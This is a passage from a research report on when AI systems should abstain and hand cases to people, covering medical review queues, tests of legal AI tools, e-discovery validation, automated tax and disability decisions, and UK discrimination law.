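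Reviewers might also start to rubber-stamp cases if most of them prove harmless. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that this could be a sensible response to a long list. Time spent on one case delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to limit the total harm from delays and mistakes will check only the riskier cases, and check those less thoroughly. Missed mistakes can return later as extra work and lengthen the list again. This result is a prediction about ideal reviewers and has not been observed in real ones by Bartolucci and Vivo. The falling recall rate in England looks similar, but readers there did not miss more cancers.

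### Setting a threshold for the staff available

A hospital can combine error costs, review times and staffing in one calculation. With the invented error rates above, and assuming an error costs as much as 20 reviews, each review of the least confident 10% of cases prevents a quarter of an error on average. This saves the cost of 5 reviews, for a net gain of 4 after subtracting the review itself. The net gain per review falls to 2 for the next tenth of cases and 0.4 for the third, and becomes a loss of 0.6 for the fourth. Where a false negative is worse than a false positive, the hospital should weight the two separately.

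Based on these factors alone, the system should decline 30% of cases. But at 40 cases an hour, that is 12 referrals, and the only reviewer can handle 10. Even 24% would be too much. Raising the rate from 20% to 24% would bring a net gain worth 0.64 reviews per hour, but the average number of patients on the list would rise from 4 to 24. That is worthwhile only if an hour of one patient's waiting matters less than about 12 seconds of the reviewer's time. Raising the rate from 15% to 20% is much easier to justify, because the net gain is worth 4 reviews per hour and the list grows by an average of only 2.5 patients. This increase is worthwhile as long as an hour of one patient's waiting matters less than about ten minutes of the reviewer's time.

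If a second reviewer shared the list, the hospital could let the AI decline the full 30% of cases, and the average case would take about nine minutes. But the two reviewers would be idle 40% of the time, so they would need other work that they could interrupt.

The hospital should then test the chosen threshold on cases it did not use to choose it. Chatrath and colleagues did this with 16 AI systems that audited medical records, using half of 750 cases to set each threshold and half to test it. When they set thresholds to just meet a target on the first half, only 46% met it on the second half. Aiming five percentage points above the target raised this to 95%.

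Their results also show that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much human review it needs. One system was right 72.5% of the time and needed people to review 29.6% of its cases. Another was right 72.8% of the time but needed people to review 39.2% to meet the same target, because it was worse at detecting its own mistakes. The researchers assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time. Under that assumption, no threshold could make any of the systems more than 90% reliable, and even a target of 85% required people to review more than 90% of cases. A hospital that wants higher reliability needs more accurate reviewers or a better model.

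Once the system is in use, the hospital should track the number of declined cases and the average and longest waits for each hour, because a daily average can hide a dangerous backlog in the afternoon. It also needs a plan for when too many cases are waiting, such as calling in a colleague. If the plan is to lower the threshold, someone should later check the cases that the model answered as a result.

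The quality of review is harder to monitor. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues advise clinics to follow their screening results closely after introducing AI. Shorter reviews or fewer recalls could mean that reviewers have become more efficient, as in England, or that they have stopped looking properly. Clinics can only tell which by following up the patients the reviewers cleared.

Hospitals could get an earlier warning by adding test cases with known answers to the list, but too many would change the behavior they are meant to measure. In a simulated screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets helped people find more real ones but almost tripled their false alarms. A few test cases a month, spread as thinly as those in the study by Evans and colleagues, would hardly change how common disease seems, but detecting a decline with so few cases could take many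 months.

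## Tests of legal research tools and language models

There is much less evidence from law than from medicine, and most of it comes from tests of AI systems on their own. A legal tool should not give a plain answer in at least four situations, and each calls for a different reply.

| Situation | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| No authority on point | A lawyer asks for opinions by a judge who never existed | The search found nothing |
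| Missing facts | A tax question leaves out the taxpayer's income | A request for the income |
| Contradictory facts | A couple files taxes both jointly and separately | A note of the conflict and a question about which is true |
| Question open in law | Appeal courts disagree and the Supreme Court has not ruled | "Unsettled", with the decisions on each side |

Unlike the other replies, "unsettled" answers the question. It is a statement about the law that a lawyer can check and act on, for instance by warning the client that either side could win. A model could also be 95% sure that a question is unsettled, and a confidence threshold should then allow that answer.

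A tool's statement that the law is unsettled can also be wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research tool Lexis+ AI said a federal appeals court had not settled what employees must prove when they claim retaliation for taking family leave, although the court had recently decided the point. A test that counted every "unsettled" answer as an abstention would mistake this error for caution.

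### The Stanford audit of 2024

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three commercial tools in the spring of 2024. Each tool searches a legal database and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Such a tool could in principle decline whenever the search finds nothing useful. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had promised this for its own product, which was to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Magesh and colleagues did not test that product.

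The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance so they could not later choose the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

People with legal training graded the answers by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited valid support, and incomplete if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant reply or gave a correct answer without citing authority. They called the remaining answers "hallucinated", meaning that the answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Most of these errors involved real cases, not invented ones. The last column below is calculated from the others.

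| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI left more than three times as many questions without a complete answer as Lexis+ AI did, but it misled the user just as often. It gave about 37 complete answers per 100 questions, and 17 of them were wrong. A random sample of 37 complete answers from Lexis+ AI would have included about eight wrong ones. A lawyer who took Ask Practical Law AI's frequent refusals as a sign of caution would have trusted its remaining answers too much.

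Magesh and colleagues attribute the tool's refusals to its small library. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often found nothing to base an answer on. Refusing for lack of material is different from recognizing that an answer is doubtful. When the researchers asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, the tool described the standard as current law, citing three articles on its reversal, one of which has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

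The refusals did help on the false-premise questions. No source supports a rule that does not exist, so the researchers counted "no pertinent sources" as a correct reply to these questions, though they counted it as incomplete on others. Lexis+ AI failed a similar test when the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it named a real case that another judge had decided.

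Better abstention would have prevented some kinds of error more easily than others. Poor searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and a tool that detected when its results did not fit the question could have declined to answer. But 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers involved faulty reasoning, often about relevant sources. The Westlaw tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because its designers had blocked citations to overruled cases. The missing citations made these claims the hardest to check, although they were the most likely to be false, so a tool that withholds a citation for this reason should also withhold the claim.

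These results are out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test and both companies have since launched other products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that both companies disputed the findings, and that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates don't measure how often a lawyer would have met an error in ordinary work. But errors have continued with newer tools. In April 2026, according to LLRX, a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool, although the cases in the brief were real.

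### A later comparison with lawyers

In July 2025, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, ran a larger comparison of three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI (*VLAIR*, 2025). Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the replies without knowing who or what had written them.

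Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025) reports that the AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, while the lawyers scored 71%. These scores are average points and include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the Stanford rates. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. They lost many points because their shorter answers left out details, which is usually less harmful than being wrong.

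The products seldom declined to answer. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they could not find the right sources, and Alexi did so twice. The scoring did little to reward declining, because no response and a wrong response both earned zero for accuracy, although a good explanation could earn partial credit. Many medical tests create the same incentive to guess.

Two of the questions show good alternatives to answering as asked. When someone asked for the current limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT suggested the Federal Election Commission's website instead of trying to answer. The lawyers got full marks on that question, so referring it to them would have worked. Another question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. Three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the right law, as the lawyers did, which was more useful than declining.

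Vals AI's legal research benchmark does not show whether the tools in the Stanford audit have improved. All the market leaders are missing from it, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. The published scores may therefore be better than those of a typical product.

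### When the right holding is missing

American judges often cite a case and summarize its holding (what that court decided) in brackets. A test called CaseHOLD removes the summary and asks a model to pick it from five similar options. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was to abstain by choosing the sixth option.

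Six of the ten models were ordinary language models. The other four were *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, so a user can set a threshold. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Picked a holding when the right one was missing | Abstained when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
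| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. How much that matters depends on how often the right authority is missing. It was missing from 31% of the test questions. Suppose that in a law firm it is missing from only 5%, or 50 of every 1,000 questions. At the same rates, Jev would abstain correctly on 35 questions and needlessly on 249, while Gemini would abstain correctly on 31 and needlessly on 40. On these figures alone, Jev would be the better choice only if picking a holding when none is right were more than 50 times as bad as abstaining needlessly.

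Demir got better results by combining models. Gemini alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of held-out questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, that rate fell to 9.4%, and needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The change is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review, which it surely is. But the 12.7% excludes questions that the system rightly flagged because the holding was missing, which a lawyer would also have to look into. Counting those, the combined system would send at least 32% of the test's questions to a person.

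If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of the true ratio, which presumably differs between a lawyer's private notes and a brief for an appeal court.

Asking a language model how sure it is would be simpler, but the answer can be misleading. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding on 60% of the questions where none was right, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%.

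Demir tested mostly small, cheap language models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. Substituting a holding also tests only one way that authority can be missing. A case that a later court has overruled, for example, would still be among the options, and the model would have to know that it is no longer valid authority.

### One statute or two

Abstaining can be right or wrong for the same question, depending on which documents the model has. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire-safety law. One rule classifies a floor as "windowless" if its openings make up no more than a thirtieth of the floor area, but a separate building decree sets out how to measure floor area. A model that has both provisions should answer that the area extends to the centerlines of the walls, while one that has only the fire-safety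 rule should choose "cannot be determined".

The researchers used GPT-4o to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions, and removed any that required only one. They then tested five models in three settings.

| Model | No provisions | One provision (abstaining is right) | Both provisions (abstaining is wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
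| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 54.4% | 86.1% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 52.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 43.0% | 84.5% |

The two columns need to be read together, because a model that always abstained would score 100% with one provision and zero with both. HyperClovaX and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate with both provisions, but HyperClovaX gave an unsupported answer more than half the time when one was missing, a difference that a law firm would have missed if it tested only complete questions.

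Some of these unsupported answers may have been correct. The models chose the right option more than half the time when given no provisions, so they probably remembered some of the law. If a model remembered how to measure floor area and answered correctly from the fire-safety rule alone, the test marked it wrong. That is strict but reasonable in law, because a lawyer needs a source to cite. A rule that a model remembers may also no longer apply, since South Korea reorganized its fire-safety codes in 2022.

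Chae and colleagues also further trained two of the models on legal text. The two models became more accurate when given either no provisions or both provisions, but worse at abstaining when one was missing. The medical models in the RadLE test of difficult scans had a similar weakness. Training in a field seems to make models more willing to answer questions about it, whether or not they have the necessary information.

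### Rewarding justified abstention

Training can also push in the other direction. Developers often use a *reward model*, which scores possible replies so that another model can learn to produce the better ones. A reward model that prefers confident answers will teach guessing, and one that prefers refusals will teach needless caution. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tried to avoid both problems:

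1. They took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it.
2. For each question, they made some sets of ten passages that included the right one and others that did not.
3. Four language models wrote replies using only the passages they received.
4. Another language model judged whether each reply attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was supported, correct and complete.
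5. The researchers paired replies to the same question and passages. If the right passage was missing, an abstention beat any answer. If it was there, an attempt beat an abstention, and a supported answer beat an unsupported one.

This produced 1,220 pairs with a clear winner. In 610 of them, the losing reply was a needless refusal, and in 347 it was an answer that should have been an abstention.

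The best reward model scored the right reply higher in 84.9% of test pairs, compared with 59.3% before training and 50% for guessing. Training on the original legal pairs raised this only to 61.9%. The abstentions in those pairs were about a tenth as long as the answers, so a model could choose by length without using the evidence. Most of the improvement came after the researchers rewrote replies to make their lengths similar. They seem to have rewritten the test pairs the same way, which may have made the test easier for the trained model.

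The untrained models also declined less reliably when the passages they were given dealt with related subjects. When the right passage was missing, they declined 95% of the time if the other passages were random, but only 74% of the time if a keyword search had chosen them. When the right passage was added to such search results, the models attempted an answer 75% of the time. They therefore made both mistakes, answering without the right passage and declining with it, about a quarter of the time. The 74% figure is more realistic for legal research tools, which nearly always return related material.

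Franzone and colleagues have not yet used their reward model to train a model that writes legal answers. They also used language models to judge the replies, and they list a check by legal experts as a next step.

### A separate check for contradictions

Clients often give inconsistent information, and a model that computes a tax bill from it may not mention the problem. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on 91 simple American tax cases. They made 78 versions with a necessary number missing and 108 with a contradiction. The models had to return the tax due or, if the facts did not determine it, no number.

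In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her husband. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated a tax of $6,621. When the researchers added a sentence saying the couple filed jointly, the model still returned $6,621. But when they asked it only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, it identified the conflict.

The researchers turned this into a safeguard. The model solves the case and, in a separate call, checks the facts for contradictions. If it reports one, the system discards the answer and abstains. The table shows how much accuracy this loses on the original cases, where an answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the true tax.

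| Model | Abstained on contradictions without the check | Abstained with the check | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0.0 |

This is a large gain for one extra call to the same model. Solving each case three times and abstaining when the answers differed would have caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no correct answers to the check, but it had few to lose, because it answered without step-by-step reasoning and got only 18% of the original cases right. The check wrongly flagged some of the original cases, but the model had already answered those incorrectly.

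The check works only for contradictions. It reported missing facts in 80% of the original cases, usually because the description left out something a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age. Abstaining on all of these cases would have made the system almost useless. Sadowski and Chudziak had designed it to ignore reports of missing facts, because the models already abstained on many cases with missing facts while solving them.

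Missing facts remained a problem for some models. Without the check, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 92% of the cases with a missing number, but Qwen3.7-Plus abstained on only 27% and returned a tax of zero on 47%, which a client could easily take to mean that they owed nothing.

How well the check works also depends on how plainly the facts conflict. The four models that were accurate on the original cases caught at least 95% of contradictions about joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. A taxpayer can have a child but no dependents, because a child must meet conditions such as an age limit to count as a dependent. To decide whether such facts conflict, a model has to apply the law as well as compare sentences, so in practice it would be safer to ask the client.

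### Without lawyers, clients or courts

None of these tests had a person take over questions that the AI had declined. The lawyers in the Vals comparison answered every question separately, so researchers could use their scores to simulate this handover, but the AI declined so few questions that the simulation would show very little.

A lawyer might also treat an abstention as evidence about the law. "No authority found" can mean that no authority exists, but also that the database is too small or the search was poor. A lawyer who assumes that no authority exists may drop a sound argument, much as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment undertreated patients after the AI declined. The lawyer might also check the tool's other citations less carefully, assuming that it declines when it is unsure. If the tool declines to answer someone without a lawyer, that person may have nobody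 else to ask.

The tests also count every false citation as one error, whether a colleague would catch it in minutes or a judge would end up reading it. They don't measure how long a lawyer needs to check an answer, and that checking could use up the time the tool saves.

An experiment could settle some of this at modest cost. Researchers could randomly assign lawyers to use a tool that always answers, the same tool with a rule for declining, or no AI, and have experts grade the memos without knowing which group wrote them. Some questions should have no directly relevant legal authority and others should be legally unsettled, so that the graders could count invented support and abandoned arguments separately.

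## How legal practice deals with cases a system cannot decide

Before a trial in the United States, Ireland and many other countries, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers call a document *responsive* if it meets the other side's request. A large company may hold millions of emails, so litigation lawyers have used software for more than a decade to avoid reading most of them. This is probably the oldest legal use of selective prediction.

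### How software and lawyers divide the documents

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes the method that is probably the most widely used, continuous active learning:

1. Reviewers, usually lawyers, mark some documents as responsive or not, and the software learns from their choices.
2. The software scores all the other documents by how likely they are to be responsive and puts the highest scores at the front of the reviewers' list.
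3. The reviewers mark those documents, and the software updates its scores.
4. The reviewers stop when they find few new responsive documents. Nobody reads the rest, known as the discard pile.

The only decision the software makes without a person is therefore to leave a document unread. A person has approved every document the company hands over, except for some that accompany a responsive document, such as attachments. FocalPoint's "no further review" label works much the same way for cervical smears.

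The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) cites American rulings from 2012 and 2015 that allowed software-assisted review. The firm knows of no ruling that declares it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive.

#### Compared with reading everything

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared software-assisted review with full manual review, using five mock requests for documents and 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. *Recall*, which medical studies call sensitivity, is the share of responsive documents that a review finds. *Precision* is the share of selected documents that are responsive.

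| | Software-assisted review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Documents that people read | 1.9% | 100% |

Chance could explain the difference in recall but not the difference in precision. The manual reviewers were law students and professional document reviewers. They read only samples, which the researchers used to calculate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

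Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed and judged 65% of the misses to be plain errors rather than close calls. In one case, a reviewer marked an email as not responsive to a request about the destruction of documents, even though its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Cormack's own university team carried out four of the five software-assisted reviews. The teams using software could also consult the senior lawyer who later ruled on disputed documents, though the manual reviewers had more detailed written guidance. Still, the results do not support the idea that having people read everything is the safest option.

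#### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers often read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what a review has missed. This resembles the random checks that Nash and colleagues want for chest X-rays cleared by AI.

Suppose a company has 100,000 emails. Its lawyers read 20,000 of them, mark 8,000 as responsive and leave 80,000 unread. They then read 1,000 of the unread emails and find 10 responsive ones, or 1%, which suggests that about 800 of the 80,000 are responsive. Estimated recall is 8,000 out of 8,800, or 91%. Sampling error alone gives a range from about 84% to 95%.

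This calculation assumes that the lawyers marked all 20,000 emails correctly. Suppose an expert now samples every pile. (The numbers are invented.)

| Pile | Emails | Share that are really responsive | Responsive emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked responsive | 8,000 | 90% | 7,200 |
| Read and marked not responsive | 12,000 | 20% | 2,400 |
| Never read | 80,000 | 1% | 800 |

The review found 7,200 of 10,400 responsive emails, so its true recall is 69%. Lawyers read and rejected most of the missed emails.

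The same thing happened in a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. A team of 24 people used active learning on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. The sample of the discard pile contained nothing responsive, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole set and identified 73 responsive ones, of which the team had found only 64%.

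Figures in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) imply that the team missed 26 of the 73. The software had left two of these in the discard pile, and reviewers had read the other 24 and marked them as not responsive. Discarding the same number of documents at random would have lost about 17 rather than two, so the software chose well which documents to leave unread. The reviewers, who were the fallback, made nearly all the errors.

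Redgrave also tested a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, which labeled every document. Its recall was 88% and its precision was 29%, compared with a precision of 39% for the team. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, reports that the tool took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team needed 1,123 hours. Cormack and Grossman, who developed a competing method, object that only the team's results had gone through a human check. If the same reviewers had had the final say on the AI's selections, its recall would have fallen to 59.5%. The check would have removed about a third of the responsive documents the AI had selected, and probably some irrelevant ones as well.

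All these figures depend on one expert's opinion being correct. Cameron reports that when the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning in 151 close cases, he changed his mind about ten and called another six borderline. No second expert checked his judgments, so it is unclear whether he corrected real mistakes or the AI's fluent reasoning misled him.

#### Barristers who disagreed

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes tests with experienced barristers in a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurance company. The barristers worked in pairs and read some of the same documents. The two in a pair agreed on between 56% and 97% of these shared documents, depending on the category. Some barristers also drifted away from the instructions over time. At one stage of a review, one was still marking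 97% of a batch as relevant while a colleague marked 3%.

The researchers compared samples of the discard pile with a fuller test that also covered documents the barristers had read. When the same barristers read the discard sample, it gave a higher recall than the fuller test in five of six categories. In one category, the discard sample gave 91% and the fuller test 59%. Harbison and colleagues suspect that reviewers apply stricter criteria to the discard sample because finding few relevant documents makes their earlier work look complete. Having other barristers read the sample didn't reliably solve the problem. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) say that recall is a valid measure only if the people who judge the sample are independent of the review. They recommend that these people judge the documents without knowing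 how the review classified them.

Some judges have begun to require better checks. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a dispute over how Express Scripts would test its software in a case about insulin prices. In April 2025, the judge rejected a plan based on the discard pile and ordered samples from all the documents. ACEDS reports a similar order in a case against Uber. A consultant who has advised plaintiffs in both cases wrote the ACEDS article, but the Redgrave results support the judges' approach. A hospital that checks only the X-rays its AI has cleared could overlook its doctors' errors in the same way.

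### Public decisions with an official as the fallback

The US Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to speed up some disability claims. According to its *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), the model is used to find claimants who are very probably disabled and whose evidence will be easy to obtain. An examiner at a state agency, not the model, decides the claim after consulting a medical or psychological expert, under the rule in the administration's *Quick Disability Determinations*. The rules have also let examiners decide such claims without consulting an expert, but only if they approve them in full, according to J. J. Keller's *Making disability determinations*.

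If the examiner cannot approve the claim in full, it goes through the ordinary procedure, according to FindLaw's *Quick disability determination process*. A mistake by the model therefore mainly affects how long people wait. If the model wrongly selects a claim, an examiner spends some time on it, and if it overlooks a deserving claim, that claim stays in the ordinary queue.

An inspector general's audit looked at 180 claims that could qualify for this or another fast track. Government Executive's *Lack of timeframes and follow-ups led Social Security to delay some priority* (2024) reports that the agency had identified and processed 96% of the priority cases, but its monitoring missed a few, which waited longer than necessary. The audit examined delays, so it doesn't show whether the examiners' decisions were right.

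German tax offices automate the decision itself. Section 155 of Germany's Fiscal Code lets a computer issue a tax assessment if there is no reason for an official to look at the return. Section 88 allows risk filters to pick out returns for an official, but officials must also examine a random selection, they can pull out any return themselves, and the authorities must regularly check that the filters work. Taxpayers can also trigger a human review by filling in a field for anything they think an official should consider. This protects people with unusual circumstances that the software might not detect.

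The random selection lets the tax authorities estimate how many errors the filters miss. Others have a harder time judging the filters, because the code forbids publishing their details where that could undermine fair and lawful taxation.

| System | What software can settle alone | What reaches a person |
|---|---|---|
| Document review by active learning | Leaving a document unread | Every document handed over, apart from some attachments |
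| US fast track for disability claims | Which claims go to the front of the line | Every approval and every denial |
| German tax assessment | The tax due on a return with no warning signs | Returns picked by a filter, by an official, at random or by the taxpayer |

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who research with a chatbot have no comparable division of work. The tools seldom decline to answer, so the lawyer has to check every citation. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings in which nobody checked the citations or the check failed.

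Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions worldwide as of late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) puts the total at 1,545 by June 4, 2026. As of October 2026, the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) had counted 1,492 entries for the United States alone, 587 of them involving a lawyer. Many of the rest presumably involved people who represented themselves. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10.

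These figures can't show how often lawyers miss an invented citation, because nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI or how many false citations lawyers remove before filing. Part of the increase may come from wider use of AI and from judges checking citations more closely. Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, and leaves out false citations that no court has written about.

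The penalties have become severe. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeal in which the court fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them pay double costs and the other side's legal fees of more than $30,000. It also describes *Couvrette*, in which the defendants repeatedly pointed out the plaintiffs' false authorities before asking for sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, a federal appeals court cited Charlotin's database as evidence of how common the problem had become. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings exist.

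Fines and rules don't seem to have made lawyers' checks reliable. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that these filings have persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses, possibly because most citations turn out to be real and checking them feels like a waste of time. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare. Lawyers could similarly miss a larger share of fake citations as the tools improve and fakes become rarer.

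Software could take over part of the check by looking up each citation in a legal database and withholding any it can't find. This form of abstention doesn't need a confidence score. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker that looks for false citations before a lawyer files them. But looking up a case shows only that it exists, and most of the errors in the Stanford audit involved real cases.

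### Hiding an uncertain prediction or showing it with a warning

The law may also limit how a system can decline. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider AI that advises a human decision-maker. The system can hide an uncertain prediction ("selective abstention") or show it with a yellow flag ("selective friction"). They argue that hiding a prediction is harder to justify under United Kingdom law than flagging it.

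They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it thinks both outcomes are equally likely. Entropy is above 0.9, for example, when the predicted probability is between about 32% and 68%, so with two possible outcomes, a threshold of 0.9 is the same as requiring about 68% confidence.

#### Loans and reoffending

In the credit example, a model predicts whether a loan applicant will default. Past discrimination has left some groups with thin or incomplete credit records, so the model's predictions for them are more often uncertain. If the lender hides uncertain predictions, loan officers will more often judge these applicants without the model's help. Sargeant and colleagues say these applicants will also wait longer and get less consistent decisions.

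A yellow flag has its own risks. The officer may ignore it and follow a biased prediction. The researchers worry most that the officer will treat the flag as a reason to refuse even when the model leans towards approval. If officers do this more often to applicants from some groups, the flag harms the people it should protect.

In the other example, a judge sees a prediction of whether an offender will reoffend. Women and ethnic minorities may get more uncertain predictions because the training data contain too few people like them. Sargeant and colleagues accept that a human decision without AI should be the baseline, and that any use of AI has to be justified against it. A judge may still have biases that affect some groups more than others, whether the prediction is hidden or flagged.

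*State v. Loomis* is a precedent for showing a prediction with warnings. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges may see a score for the risk of reoffending at sentencing if the report carries five written warnings and the score is not the only basis for the sentence. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges much more skeptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and seeing the score can influence them anyway.

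#### The discrimination argument

Under the Equality Act 2010, *direct* discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Sargeant and colleagues think that an uncertainty threshold probably doesn't do this, since uncertainty also depends on things like data quality. *Indirect* discrimination is more likely. A court would ask three questions:

1. Does the organization apply a rule to everyone? An uncertainty threshold is such a rule.
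2. Does the rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage? Sargeant and colleagues argue that being sent more often into a less consistent process is enough.
3. Is the rule a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim? Reducing wrong decisions is a legitimate aim, but the organization would have to explain why a less discriminatory method would not do.

A yellow flag is one such method, because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker loses no information. Sargeant and colleagues also suggest recalibrating the model or setting different thresholds for different groups. But treating people differently because of their race or sex, as separate thresholds could, may itself be direct discrimination, which the law almost never allows.

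Public bodies have a further duty to look for discrimination before and while using a system. In the *Bridges* case, an appeal court found that a Welsh police force had broken this duty by not properly checking its facial recognition software for bias, and this finding did not require proof that the software was biased.

In the set-up that Sargeant and colleagues define, a person decides every case, so hiding a prediction need not delay the decision. Delay is a stronger objection to hiding predictions when a lender automates cases with high-confidence predictions and sends only the uncertain ones to an officer.

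#### What counts as human judgment

A 2025 law relaxed Britain's limits on fully automated decisions. Organizations can now make most such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards don't apply if a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, which gives organizations a reason to add a reviewer who merely approves what the AI suggests.

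Flagging an uncertain prediction seems to involve the officer more, because they see both the prediction and a reason to question it. But an officer who always agrees with flagged predictions adds little. When a system hides its uncertain predictions, the officer has to think about those cases but may accept the confident predictions without checking them. Sargeant and colleagues therefore recommend that organizations record each flag and require decision-makers to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the prediction.

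#### The question that the legal argument leaves open

Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that whether flagging uncertain predictions leads to better decisions than hiding them is an empirical question. They call for research on whether people override flagged predictions more often for some groups than for others. The findings could change the legal conclusion, because flagging is hardly a better alternative to hiding if it makes decisions worse or more biased. The experiments with clinicians, radiologists and fact-checkers gave mixed results on hiding uncertain predictions, and none tested a yellow flag in a loan or sentencing decision.

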